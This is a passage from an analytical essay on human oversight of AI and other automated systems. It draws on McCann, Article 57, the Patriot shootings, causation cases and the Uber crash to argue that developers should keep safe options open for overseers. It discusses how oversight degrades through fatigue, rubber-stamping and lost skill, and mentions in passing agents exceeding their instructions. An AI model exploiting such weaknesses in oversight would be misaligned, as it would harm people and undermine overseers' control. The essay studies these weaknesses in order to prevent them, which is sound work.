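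Hidden uncertainty therefore makes an overseer more likely to err when she still has a safe option but what the screen shows leads her away from it. It can also delay her involvement until no safe option remains, forcing her to choose among harmful ones.

### Skills lost through disuse

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in industrial plants. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about what is going on. Yet designers still expect the operator to take over when the machine fails, which is when the work is hardest.

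Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents and put it more strongly, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that agents produce more material than anyone can review, so users fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a plan because it reads well. While the agent does the work, users also get less practice at the thinking they need to check it. They add that developers may then train new systems on the users' approvals. If tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the next system will learn to produce more of it, and reviewing it properly will become even harder.

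Each step is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of declining ability among people who use AI for long periods, developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing essays differs greatly from overseeing an agent, and people can misjudge their own decline. The training loop is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential". The two experiments on approving requests were too short to settle the question, since Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes and those of Hossain and colleagues about 20. A proper study would follow overseers for months alongside similar people who still did the work by hand, then test how both groups handle the same failure.

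Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the agent is still working. They agree that better tools are part of the answer. The results of Hossain and colleagues suggest that tools could be a large part of it, at least for the first 20 minutes, but a clearer screen will not restore a skill that somebody has lost.

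In the control room, operators can lose an option by losing skill. Suppose the company keeps the manual desk but lets the agent handle every fault for two years. The operator once needed 20 seconds to isolate a substation, but may now need a minute, which is too long to meet the deadline. If her colleagues are also too slow, she faces a forced choice, just as if the company had closed the desk. If she is rusty but can still finish in time, she is more likely to make a mistake.

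Besides practice and rotation, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. An employer that does this learns how well its oversight works before an accident happens, and can hardly claim afterwards that it didn't know.

### Authority that overseers pay for using

An overseer who has the power to stop a system may still have good reasons not to stop it. Sterz and colleagues gave the example of staff who must justify every override in writing. A productivity target can also discourage overrides, even if it doesn't mention them, because each refusal slows the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that practitioners may keep approving requests because of fatigue and pressure to deliver, not growing trust.

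Attempts to improve oversight can make this worse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the agent, because a falling rate of disagreement may indicate fatigue. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to evaluate performance. An overseer who knows her manager counts her overrides may start to consider the count when deciding whether to override the agent.

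The experimental evidence on this mechanism is thin. Yan paid every participant $10 whatever they decided, and Hossain and colleagues paid their volunteers nothing, so nobody lost money by refusing a request. People whose bonus depended on finishing the task would probably have approved more requests.

Pressure of this kind rarely amounts to a forced choice. An operator who would lose a bonus by shutting down a dangerous process can still prevent serious harm, and she ought to do so. But her employer has made her less likely to do it, and anyone judging her conduct should consider what she would have lost.

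### Dependence on the system

The operator's stop button is dangerous because nothing except the agent is balancing the network. In the first months after the company installed the agent, staff probably still used a manual desk every day, so stopping the agent would have been an inconvenience. Pressing the same button became more harmful as the company closed the alternatives one by one.

The regulator and the company could still switch off Waymo's freeway service with little harm, because passengers could take a slower route or another taxi. The service had been running in only five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). After California's order, the company stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country too.

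Even so, there may have been some harm. Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) reports that Waymo promotes data showing that its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. If that is right, every passenger who goes back to a human driver faces a somewhat higher risk. But the data are the company's own, and a general comparison does not show how safe the cars are near freeway construction. Crash figures also leave out harms such as delayed ambulances, and a CNN investigation that Maxwell summarises found that the cars were disrupting emergency responses.

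If robotaxis replaced most taxis and human drivers left the trade, a regulator who found a dangerous fault would have to choose between leaving the cars on the road and stranding people who had no other way to reach a hospital. Such dependence forces overseers to choose between harms, even when they aren't at the controls. Managers and regulators may have months to think about switching a system off and still find no harmless way to do it.

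## Whether the planning duty applies to those who build and deploy AI

The planning duty binds states, but most of the overseers described so far work for private companies. The duty, or something very like it, already applies to police forces and armies when they use AI to help decide where to direct force, because they belong to the state. Extending it to an electricity company or a software firm requires a longer argument, and some steps in that argument are weaker than others.

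### Police forces and armies

Suppose a European police force connects its street cameras to software that looks for guns. The software gives a 60% chance that a man at a station is holding one, and the control room tells armed officers that there is a man with a gun. They shoot him as he reaches for his phone. A court could apply *McCann* here without extending it. It might well clear the officers, who honestly believed what they had heard, and still find the state in breach because its control room had reported a 60% chance as a fact. The court could also examine how carefully the force had tested the software, since the judges in *Güleç* treated the choice of equipment as part of the preparation.

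Hiring a private firm would not release the government from the duty. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, a state that authorises private bodies to use potentially lethal force must limit their powers, monitor them and ensure they are adequately trained. The state remains responsible if they break the rules.

In war, the main rules on planning come from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible, and they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it later becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, the attacking side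 must cancel or suspend the attack.

These rules are looser than the planning duty in *McCann*. They let an army kill enemy fighters without considering arrest, and they allow some civilian deaths. But the two bodies of law overlap, because the UN Human Rights Committee considers that an army also violates civilians' right to life if it endangers them by failing to take the required precautions.

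Article 57 is the better guide to who within an organisation should answer for a mistake, because the Strasbourg court does not need to divide blame among those involved. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, points out that commanders usually rely on intelligence they cannot check in person, and he finds liability at every stage. The intelligence service is responsible if its information is unreliable. The commander is responsible if the information was good and he decided wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith.

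Quéguiner also considers targets that appear suddenly, when an army has no time for its normal procedures. The army may then use a faster procedure with criteria set in advance, but that procedure must still allow practical precautions. An army therefore cannot justify a careless review by saying that it designed the review to be quick.

### Weapons and target lists

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, distinguishes weapons that choose their own targets from software that advises people. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after someone activates it. Almost all such weapons in use today have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. Whatever the machine does, human commanders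 and combatants keep their legal duties.

An operator's power to intervene is of little use if she cannot tell what the weapon is about to do. In a later position paper, the ICRC (2026) warns that when a weapon's workings are too opaque for its user to understand or predict, the user lacks control over its effects, and the weapon may be unlawful by its nature. The UN Human Rights Committee's view is that states should not develop autonomous weapons and put them into operation unless it has been established that their use respects the right to life. For a state that builds its own weapons, this is a planning duty that begins at the design stage.

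Software that only advises is now more common in targeting. According to the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), AI decision support is fully integrated into current armed conflicts, mostly for planning attacks, choosing targets and assessing the results. A person still approves each strike, so the formal decision is human. The Gospel, for example, recommended bombing targets in Gaza to Israeli analysts. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), the US Army lawyer DiNapoli quotes the Israeli military's stated goal of a full match between the system's recommendation and the identification people carry out.

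In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* gave a less reassuring account of a related system, Lavender, which marked individuals as suspected fighters. One of the six Israeli intelligence officers it interviewed described spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing but a stamp of approval. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts had to examine every target independently.

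If the officer's account is accurate, he had twenty seconds, less time than volunteers in the approval experiment took to decide from a full log whether an AI agent should send a file. That would not be enough time to seek more information when in doubt, which Quéguiner thinks Article 57 requires. But a short final check does not prove a breach, because somebody may have verified the target properly earlier. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that armies using such software must exhaust their precautions before and while they weigh civilian harm. An investigator should find out who set the pace of approvals and what checks that person believed had already taken place.

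### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen on their own side. A Patriot's computer classifies the objects on its radar, and a human crew decided to fire on the Tornado.

The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the computer had misclassified the plane as a radar-homing missile. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They thought holding fire might get them killed, but it would have been safe, and the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

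The inquiry listed several earlier decisions that had contributed. The criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threats in Iraq. The battery had gone into action before its own communications equipment arrived, so it had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Its crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice in spotting false alarms.

Article 57 does not apply here because it protects civilians, and the dead were airmen on the same side as the crew. But the reasoning in *McCann* fits closely, because the crew had a safe option that they could not see because of their equipment and training, both of which other people had chosen long before the Tornado appeared. A human did approve the shot, so requiring human approval would not have changed the outcome.

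### Where human control belongs

In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, the management professor Michael Santoro argues that armies should rely less on the person who gives the final approval. He thinks the human override is least reliable when the stakes are highest, because the operator is under stress, short of time and no better informed than the machine. Any system has to trade missed threats against harm to innocent people. Santoro wants senior people to set that balance in advance, as policy, and operators to watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong instead of second-guessing single decisions.

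He answers the objection that combat is too unpredictable for this by arguing that a frightened human will probably also fail in a situation too new for a well-trained model. That is often true, but he assumes that the human has no more information than the machine. A Patriot crew with a working link to other units might have learned that friendly planes were returning along that route. Planners can make a human check much more valuable by giving the person information the system lacks.

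DiNapoli defends "meaningful human control", which he defines as the ability of a human to understand and shape a system's outcomes. He rejects the phrase "human in the loop" because it covers anyone present, including someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on. In his account, people can exercise control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and the less they do in one role, the more they must do in the others. He doesn't insist that anyone be able to stop an individual attack. A system that shoots down incoming mortar rounds faster than a person can react may still be under human control if engineers have set its limits and tested it thoroughly.

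DiNapoli and Santoro agree on most of what matters here, but they differ over what a person at the controls might add. DiNapoli imagines an armed drone following enemy fighters through a city. It lawfully fires when few civilians are near and kills several of them, although none would have been near one block further on. He thinks a human might have waited. Santoro could reply that a designer who cared about those civilians should have programmed the drone to wait, and he would be right about this example. DiNapoli's argument is stronger wherever designers have failed to imagine the situation, which will happen in any long war.

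Neither discusses the planning duty. Both write about the American military and accept that when control shifts to engineers, procurement officers and trainers, responsibility shifts with it. Private companies also design systems, buy them and train people to use them.

### The argument for private companies

The case for extending the duty to private companies rests on four premises:

1. Anyone who controls the conditions in which another person must decide about serious harm has to plan so that a harmless option, or at least a less harmful one, stays open.
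2. Developers and deployers control those conditions for overseers.
3. The harms at stake are comparable to those that the planning duty exists to prevent.
4. A business does not escape the duty by being private.

If all four premises are true, developers and deployers have a duty to plan so that overseers do not face forced choices. No known court or scholar has made the argument in this form. Much of its appeal comes from how closely the three failures in Gibraltar resemble mistakes in the design and use of AI.

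The authorities in Gibraltar missed an earlier and safer moment to act when they let the suspects cross the border to collect better evidence. The electricity company did something similar when it closed the desk to save money, and so did Waymo if it failed to learn from the emergency call that went wrong six months before the San Francisco power cut. But the police at the border were looking for three known people, whereas a company usually faces a small chance that something will go wrong at an unknown time. Its failure to act is much easier to condemn after a specific warning, such as a near miss or a failed test.

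The commanders also passed on guesses as facts. An AI system does this when its screen shows a 2% chance as a certainty. The designers have less excuse than the commanders did, because people drop doubts from a spoken report as they pass it on, while software can carry a probability from the calculation to the screen unchanged. The developer must also check the agent's estimates against what happens. If events that the agent rates at 2% happen 20% of the time, displaying the figure will only make the operator confident in a mistake.

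The soldiers' training to keep shooting until a suspect was dead has two counterparts. The more obvious is the overseer's habit of approving whatever the agent requests. The other is what the system does by default after she approves or runs out of time. An agent that carries out twenty steps after a single approval, and cannot be halted halfway, is perhaps the closer match, because one decision again sets off a sequence that nobody can easily interrupt. The judges in *McCann* thought such training called for greater care over the information beforehand. By the same reasoning, if an overseer cannot withdraw her approval, the developer should make sure she is especially well informed before she gives it.

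### Whether control creates a duty

The resemblance between states and those who build and deploy AI does not by itself show that both owe the planning duty. States may owe it because of something specific to them, such as their power to send armed people after a suspect. Article 57 suggests a broader basis, because it addresses whoever plans the attack, and the law of war also binds non-state armed groups. In both settings, planners have much more time, information and power over a situation than the people who will have to face it. Van den Hoven and colleagues relied on a similar idea when they argued that engineers must make it possible for users to do what they ought to do.

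The premise is too strong as worded, though. A road engineer controls the conditions in which drivers decide whether to swerve, but nobody expects the engineer to make a harmless swerve possible on every stretch of road. The premise becomes plausible if it requires only reasonable care to keep a better option open. The European Court of Human Rights requires little more than this of states, since it now asks whether they took appropriate care.

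### Who controls the overseer's choices

Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* sets out six dimensions of human control that an earlier NATO research team had developed. They include the user's freedom to choose among courses of action, her ability to change what the system does, the time she has, and how well she understands both the situation and the system. Other people had settled nearly all of these for the operator in the control room before her shift began. Where they are missing, the result is "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes a person to satisfy a policy or absorb the blame.

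A collision in 2017 shows how much designers can control what a crew does. The American destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. DiNapoli recounts that the Navy first blamed the crew's mistakes and later charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made those mistakes more likely. In the mode the crew was using, another station could take over the steering on its own, and the crew lost track of which station had it. According to a report that DiNapoli cites, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences.

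The harder objection is that no single organisation controls an overseer's situation. Boardman and McNeish list regulators, designers, testers, trainers and commanders among the many who influence a military system, and a similar range of people influences civilian systems. In *McCann* the court could combine what different officials knew because they all served one state. But a developer and its customer are separate businesses, and each may reasonably claim not to know what the other was doing.

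Dividing the duty by what each party controlled answers most of this objection. In DiNapoli's example, a commander orders a drone to attack a man in a blue hat, and the drone kills a civilian. If many men in the area wore blue hats, the fault lies with the people who set the description. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, it may lie with the designers and testers. If the drone could never tell the two colours apart and nobody had told the commander, it may lie with the people who trained its operators. In the control room, the developer would similarly be responsible for the screen and for how the agent behaves when someone stops it, while the company would be responsible for the staffing and the desk.

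The developer may assume that every customer keeps a manual desk, and the customer may assume that the agent can be stopped safely without one. Each assumption might be reasonable on its own, but together they leave the operator without a fallback. A workable duty would therefore have to require each party to tell the other what it is relying on and to check the combined system before it goes live. Boardman and McNeish recommend such a reassessment whenever an organisation joins several systems together. Without it, the analogy with *McCann* is at its weakest, because the overall plan may be bad even though no one made it.

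### Harms other than killing

The strictest rule in the Strasbourg cases, that force must be "absolutely necessary", applies to killings by agents of the state. It would be a mistake to apply this rule to a blackout, because a blackout is not a use of force and the electricity company does not intend to hurt anyone.

But Article 2 also requires states to safeguard life against accidents and other dangers, and the standard for this duty is milder. The UN Human Rights Committee says the matching duty under its own treaty is to take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats, without disproportionate burdens. That duty covers deaths that result from a failure to act, and a state can violate it even if nobody dies. Most overseers' cases belong under this milder duty. The planning cases still show what careful preparation involves, but they do not supply the standard of necessity.

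The comparison must also stay limited to cases where people could die or be seriously injured, such as when a hospital loses power or a robotaxi blocks an ambulance. Stretching the right to life to cover an agent that deletes somebody's messages or buys an unwanted lounge pass would make the argument easy to dismiss.

### States, companies and private danger

The Convention binds states, so a company cannot be taken to court in Strasbourg. It does not follow that the dangers a company creates fall outside the law on the right to life.

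The leading case is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, and the refuse engulfed the slum houses below, killing 39 people. Experts had warned of such an explosion two years earlier. The European Court of Human Rights found Turkey in breach, partly because the authorities had not installed a gas-extraction system in time. It held that states must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities, and must require everyone concerned to take practical measures to protect the public. The court applied this to any activity, public or private. Because the tip was public, however, the case is better evidence of the general principle than of how strictly judges would review a government's supervision of a private firm.

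The UN Human Rights Committee is more explicit about companies. It expects states to supervise private transport firms and private hospitals, among others, to prevent unlawful deaths. It also expects them to regulate companies based in their territory whose activities directly and foreseeably affect lives abroad, which would include many AI developers. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and argue that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against grave harm. The danger in the control room can be addressed without that principle, because engineers already understand what happens when a network has no fallback.

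All of these duties fall on governments. If a regulator licensed the agent and never asked how an operator could safely stop it, the state might be in breach, but the company would not be. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, do call on companies to avoid causing or contributing to human rights harms, and to look for such harms in advance through due diligence. They also cover harms directly linked to a company's products through its business relationships, which fits the case of a developer whose customer runs the system. But the principles are not legally binding and do not create new duties in international law.

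The fourth premise is therefore sound as a claim about what companies ought to do and what states should require them to do. It is true of existing law only where a state has passed a law to that effect or where ordinary liability for accidents already covers the case.

### When not deploying also costs lives

AI systems can save lives, and a duty that discouraged companies from using them could do more harm than good. Waymo's figures suggest that its cars crash less than human drivers, and a system that intercepts mortar rounds would protect nobody if it had to wait for a human to react. The dissenters in *McCann* made a similar point about the risk of a second attack.

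The objection is strong against anyone who wants to ban the system, but much weaker against someone who wants a safer version. Suppose the agent's quick handling of routine faults prevents one casualty a year that human operators would not have prevented. On the invented figures used earlier, closing the desk causes 0.19 casualties a year. The company can fairly say that an agent without a desk is better than no agent, by 0.81 casualties a year. But an agent with a desk is better still, and the lives the agent saves do not explain why the company closed the desk.

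The difficult case is when the desk is so expensive that the company would give up the agent rather than pay for it. Requiring the desk would then result in 0.81 more casualties a year. A sensible planning duty would let the company go ahead without the desk, as long as it could show that the cost was real and that it had looked for cheaper ways to give the operator a safe option. Without these conditions, any business could escape the duty by threatening to withdraw.

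### What the doctrine adds to negligence law

Negligence law already covers much of the planning duty. Companies can be liable for careless preparation, as the deputies were under California law in the *Mendez* case. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that in many courts only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not exactly how it came about. A company therefore cannot defend itself by saying nobody could have predicted what its agent would do, when everyone knows that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. Courts also weigh the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm, as one would weigh the cost of the desk against the casualties it prevents.

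The planning duty would add little to an injured customer's claim for compensation. She would still have to show that the company's carelessness caused her injury, and rightly so, because the company would be paying for that particular injury. The court in *McCann* did not require such proof, but it awarded the families no damages.

The duty is more useful to regulators and accident investigators, who do not have to wait until someone is hurt. They could examine a near miss, or a control room where nothing has yet gone wrong, and consider the same points as the Strasbourg judges: whether there was an earlier chance to intervene, how much the operator was told about the uncertainty, what she was trained to do, and who was ready to help the injured. A negligence trial may also cover these points, but only if somebody sues and the lawyers raise them.

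Governments can also take a company to court over its preparations. Blycha and colleagues describe a case that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case concerns the developer's precautions rather than the conduct of whoever was operating the system, though it does not involve overseers left with only harmful options.

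## Whether the overseer's own decision shifts responsibility away from the designer

If the operator stops the agent and 60,000 homes lose power, the electricity company and the developer can both point out that she pressed the button. Courts often accept this defence, because they tend to treat a later person's free decision as ending an earlier person's responsibility. They are much less willing to accept it when the earlier person left the later one with little choice.

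### Free decisions and forced ones

To decide who caused a harm, a court usually first asks whether it would have happened without the defendant's conduct. That test alone would count too many people as causes. The blackout would not have happened if nobody had connected the town to the network, but it would be absurd to blame the people who did. Judges therefore look for a closer connection between the conduct and the harm. A later decision by someone else can break that connection, and lawyers call such a decision an intervening act.

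The Court of Appeal's *Wallace, R v* (2018) sets out the English criminal rule, drawing on a leading textbook. If a third person's act was "free, deliberate and informed", the defendant is not liable for the result, even if it was foreseeable. If the act was not all three, the defendant avoids liability only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the act. The rule rests on respect for adults of sound mind, whom the law treats as able to make their own decisions. In 2007 the House of Lords applied that idea to a man who had filled a syringe with heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. It held that the supplier had not caused the drug to be administered, because the user had knowingly chosen to inject it.

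In *Wallace*, a woman threw sulphuric acid over her former partner, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain. Fifteen months later, doctors in Belgium lawfully ended his life at his request. The trial judge withdrew the murder charge because the victim and the doctors had acted voluntarily. The Court of Appeal disagreed, reasoning that the attack had forced on him a choice he would never otherwise have faced, so a jury could find that she had caused his death. The court ordered a new trial, where the jury acquitted her of murder. Under the ruling, a forced decision does not necessarily break the chain of causation, and juries decide whether it did.

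The man in *Wallace* was fully conscious, and his doctors were satisfied that nobody was pressuring him. A person can decide calmly and competently and still not be free in the sense that matters here. The operator may be just as clear-headed when she chooses the blackout over the risk to the hospital.

### Jumping from a coach

Judges developed the civil version of this idea in stagecoach cases. LawTeacher's *Jones v Boyce* (2018), a summary for students, describes an 1816 English case. A defective rein broke as a coach was going downhill, and the coachman steered for the side of the road. A passenger at the back jumped off and broke his leg. The coach then came to rest against a post without overturning, so he would have been safer in his seat. He still won damages from the owner. The jury had only to decide whether jumping was reasonable in the position the owner's neglect had put him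 in.

*Saltonstall et ux. v. Stockton et al* (1838), from the federal circuit court in Maryland, states the principle more fully. A passenger leapt from a coach after the horses turned off the road, and the coach fell on her and crippled her for life. Her husband blamed the coach's drunken driver. The owners replied that she had caused her own injury, since the four passengers who stayed inside were not badly hurt. Justice Roger Taney told the jury that if the driver's negligence had left her only "a choice of perils", the owners were responsible for the consequences, even if she had picked the worse one.

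This covers an operator who reasonably approves the agent's plan when stopping it would have been better, but not everything a trapped person might do. In *Clay v TUI UK Ltd* (2018), a hotel guest who was stuck on a balcony, but in no immediate danger, fell while trying to cross to the next one. The Law Society of Scotland's *Risky act in jumping balconies was novus actus* (2018) reports that his decision broke the chain of causation. Judges in such cases consider how foreseeable the later conduct was, how unreasonable it was, and how free and informed the choice was. These are all matters of degree, so a company cannot expect a court to classify its operator's decision as simply "free" or "forced".

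The coach cases fit AI overseers imperfectly. The passengers were claiming for their own injuries, whereas an overseer's decision mostly hurts other people. The passengers also knew nothing about the rein or the driver when they took their seats, but an operator may have known for months that the manual desk was closed. The principle also applies only if someone was negligent. Taney added that if extreme cold had disabled the driver through nobody's fault, the owners would owe nothing.

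He also made the owners prove that they had taken proper care. He reasoned that passengers could not be expected to know the state of the harness or to find the fault in a steamboat's complicated machinery. People injured by an AI system are in much the same position, and so is its overseer, who seldom has access to the design files.

### The hostage on the stairs

*R v Pagett* (1983), a Court of Appeal case, concerns harm to a third person. In June 1980 David Pagett, armed with a shotgun, seized Gail Kinchen, a sixteen-year-old who was pregnant by him, and took her to his flat in Birmingham. When he came out pushing her in front of him, the two police officers on the landing backed up a dark staircase. He fired at them and they fired back instinctively, unable to see that he was using her as a shield. Three of their bullets hit her, and she later died of her wounds.

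The jury convicted Pagett of manslaughter, and the appeal judges upheld the verdict. They held that when a defendant's act causes someone to act reasonably in self-defence or to carry out a legal duty, that response does not break the chain of causation. An intervening act relieves the defendant only if it was "so independent of the act of the accused" (quoted in the case summary *Pagett, Regina v*) that it should count as the sole cause. The defendant's act need not be the main cause of death, as long as it contributed significantly.

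The reasoning resembles that of *McCann*, and makes it unsurprising that a jury convicted the officer whose lie led to the Harding Street raid. *Pagett* fits the operator's situation better than the coach cases do, because the person who died had no part in the decision to shoot. If the operator makes a reasonable choice while doing her job, whoever made that choice necessary should remain responsible.

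*Pagett* is a limited guide here because the defendant was committing violent crimes on purpose, whereas closing a control desk is lawful and may even be sensible. Judges do not fully separate causation from fault, though the two are distinct in principle. In *Wallace*, the Court of Appeal quoted a Canadian judgment under which courts should consider whether holding the accused responsible would punish "a moral innocent". A court may well be more willing to find that a kidnapper caused a death than that a careful engineer did.

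The timing also differs, since Pagett fired moments before the police did, while the company closed the desk a year before the alarm. This gap matters less after *Wallace*, where the judges accepted a delay of fifteen months because the victim was still suffering the effects of the attack. The desk was likewise still missing when the alarm went off. But a year gives other people time to make free and informed decisions. If an independent safety manager studied the closure and approved it, the developer could argue that this decision broke the chain of causation, and would have much better reason to say so than it would about the operator's decision.

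### Mistakes and misconduct by the overseer

An operator's careless mistake in handling the alarm would rarely clear the company that created the danger, if the reasoning in *R v Cheshire* (1991) applies. In that case, which the Court of Appeal discusses in *Wallace*, a gunshot victim died in hospital two months later of a complication of his treatment. The judges held that even negligent treatment would not relieve the gunman of responsibility unless it was so independent of his acts, and so powerful a cause of death, that his own contribution became insignificant.

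An operator's decision can shift responsibility away from the designer if she has a safe option, knows about it and chooses to do harm instead. If the desk still worked and she let the hospital lose power out of spite, neither the company nor the developer would be responsible merely for having put her at the controls.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the overseer has a safe option but misses it because she isn't paying attention. An injured person who acts carelessly can lose his claim. Solicitors Journal's *What constitutes a novus actus interveniens?* quotes Lord Reid's judgment against a man whose leg was liable to give way after an accident at work, and who hurt himself again by leaping on a staircase. But *Third Party Intervention in Tort* opens with a passage from another case, in which Lord Reid held that the law often holds a defendant responsible even though one link in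 the chain of causation is "deliberate human action". In that case, young offenders escaped from their supervisors and damaged a yacht. Preventing such things was the supervisors' job, so they could hardly call the escape an independent event.

Designers of systems that need human oversight are in a similar position. Vigilance fades, so a designer who relies on a human to catch the machine's errors has to allow for lapses of attention. One ordinary lapse should not be enough to relieve the designer of responsibility.

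### Elish's moral crumple zone

According to these authorities, the law should not place all the responsibility on an overseer who had little control, but public opinion may do so anyway. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an accident can fall on a person with limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

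Elish's two main cases are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of an Air France airliner in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, and an auxiliary tank that stayed full misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. It later emerged that managers had put up with weeks of trouble from a clogged pipe to avoid shutting down the reactor, and that staff had been told to cut corners when testing valves.

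On the Air France flight in 2009, ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the crew to fly the plane. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The plane slowed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer held it up. When the nose was at its steepest, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and was replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

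Both crews had a safe option, so neither faced a forced choice, but their instruments and training hid that option from them. Elish does not deny that the crews made mistakes, but she objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation. She also gives a structural reason why pilots get blamed. The authorities certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed.

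People who borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" often forget the limits of Elish's argument. She writes about cultural perceptions of blame, particularly in America, and leaves legal liability aside. She also does not think that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to the technician that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer. By the time the story came out, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians had had no way of seeing the fault themselves.

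The author chose only two accidents and one counterexample, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. They do suggest that it can be expected when the news breaks before anyone has investigated, and when the operator could see that something was wrong.

### Experiments on blame

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a paper for a conference in Utrecht, reports two online experiments that tested whether people blame the overseer. The 780 participants read about a hospital whose AI system misclassified an incoming patient, who died as a result. They then rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

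In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions of the story, in which the nurse had to authorise the system's decisions, could step in when necessary, or had no part in them. Whether she authorised decisions or merely supervised made almost no difference, so Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch, which lawyers and regulators consider important, seems not to have affected these readers' ratings. But the ratings of a nurse with either role differed from those of a nurse with no role by at least 1.39 standard deviations, which is a very large gap. The gap was about half that size for the IT staff and the board, and the AI system's rating hardly changed.

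The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied how well the system was designed. In half the stories, the system met two conditions for meaningful human control that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018: it responded to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, and at least one person understood what it could and could not do. In the other half, it failed them. Failing the conditions changed the ratings of the IT staff and the board but had no detectable effect on the nurse's.

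The people at the top got more blame while the nurse got no less, so the paper is not quite right to call this a shift of blame up the chain. Readers apparently did not think of responsibility as a fixed amount to be shared out. The effect was modest, accounting for about 2% of the variation in the ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board.

If the finding holds up, a company will not clear its operators in the public's eyes by proving that its designers were at fault. But neither experiment varied whether the nurse had a safe option, so they do not show how people judge someone who had none. The drone experiment described earlier suggests that overseers without a meaningful choice feel less connected to the outcome, but it is unknown whether onlookers also hold them less responsible.

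### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the last few seconds from the investigators' report.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
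|---|---|
| 6 | The operator was already looking down |
| 5.6 | The car detected the pedestrian, but then kept misclassifying her |
| 1.5 | It predicted a collision for the first time |
| 0.2 | It gave the operator its first warning |
| 0.02 | She took the wheel |

The software had no way to classify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board also found that Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second after detecting a hazard, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and had not made it alert the operator during that second. Elish adds that Uber's software switched off the Volvo's own automatic brakes, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

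The operator was partly responsible for the crash. The investigators concluded that she had been distracted by her phone for much of the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She had a safe option for several seconds but did not use it. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

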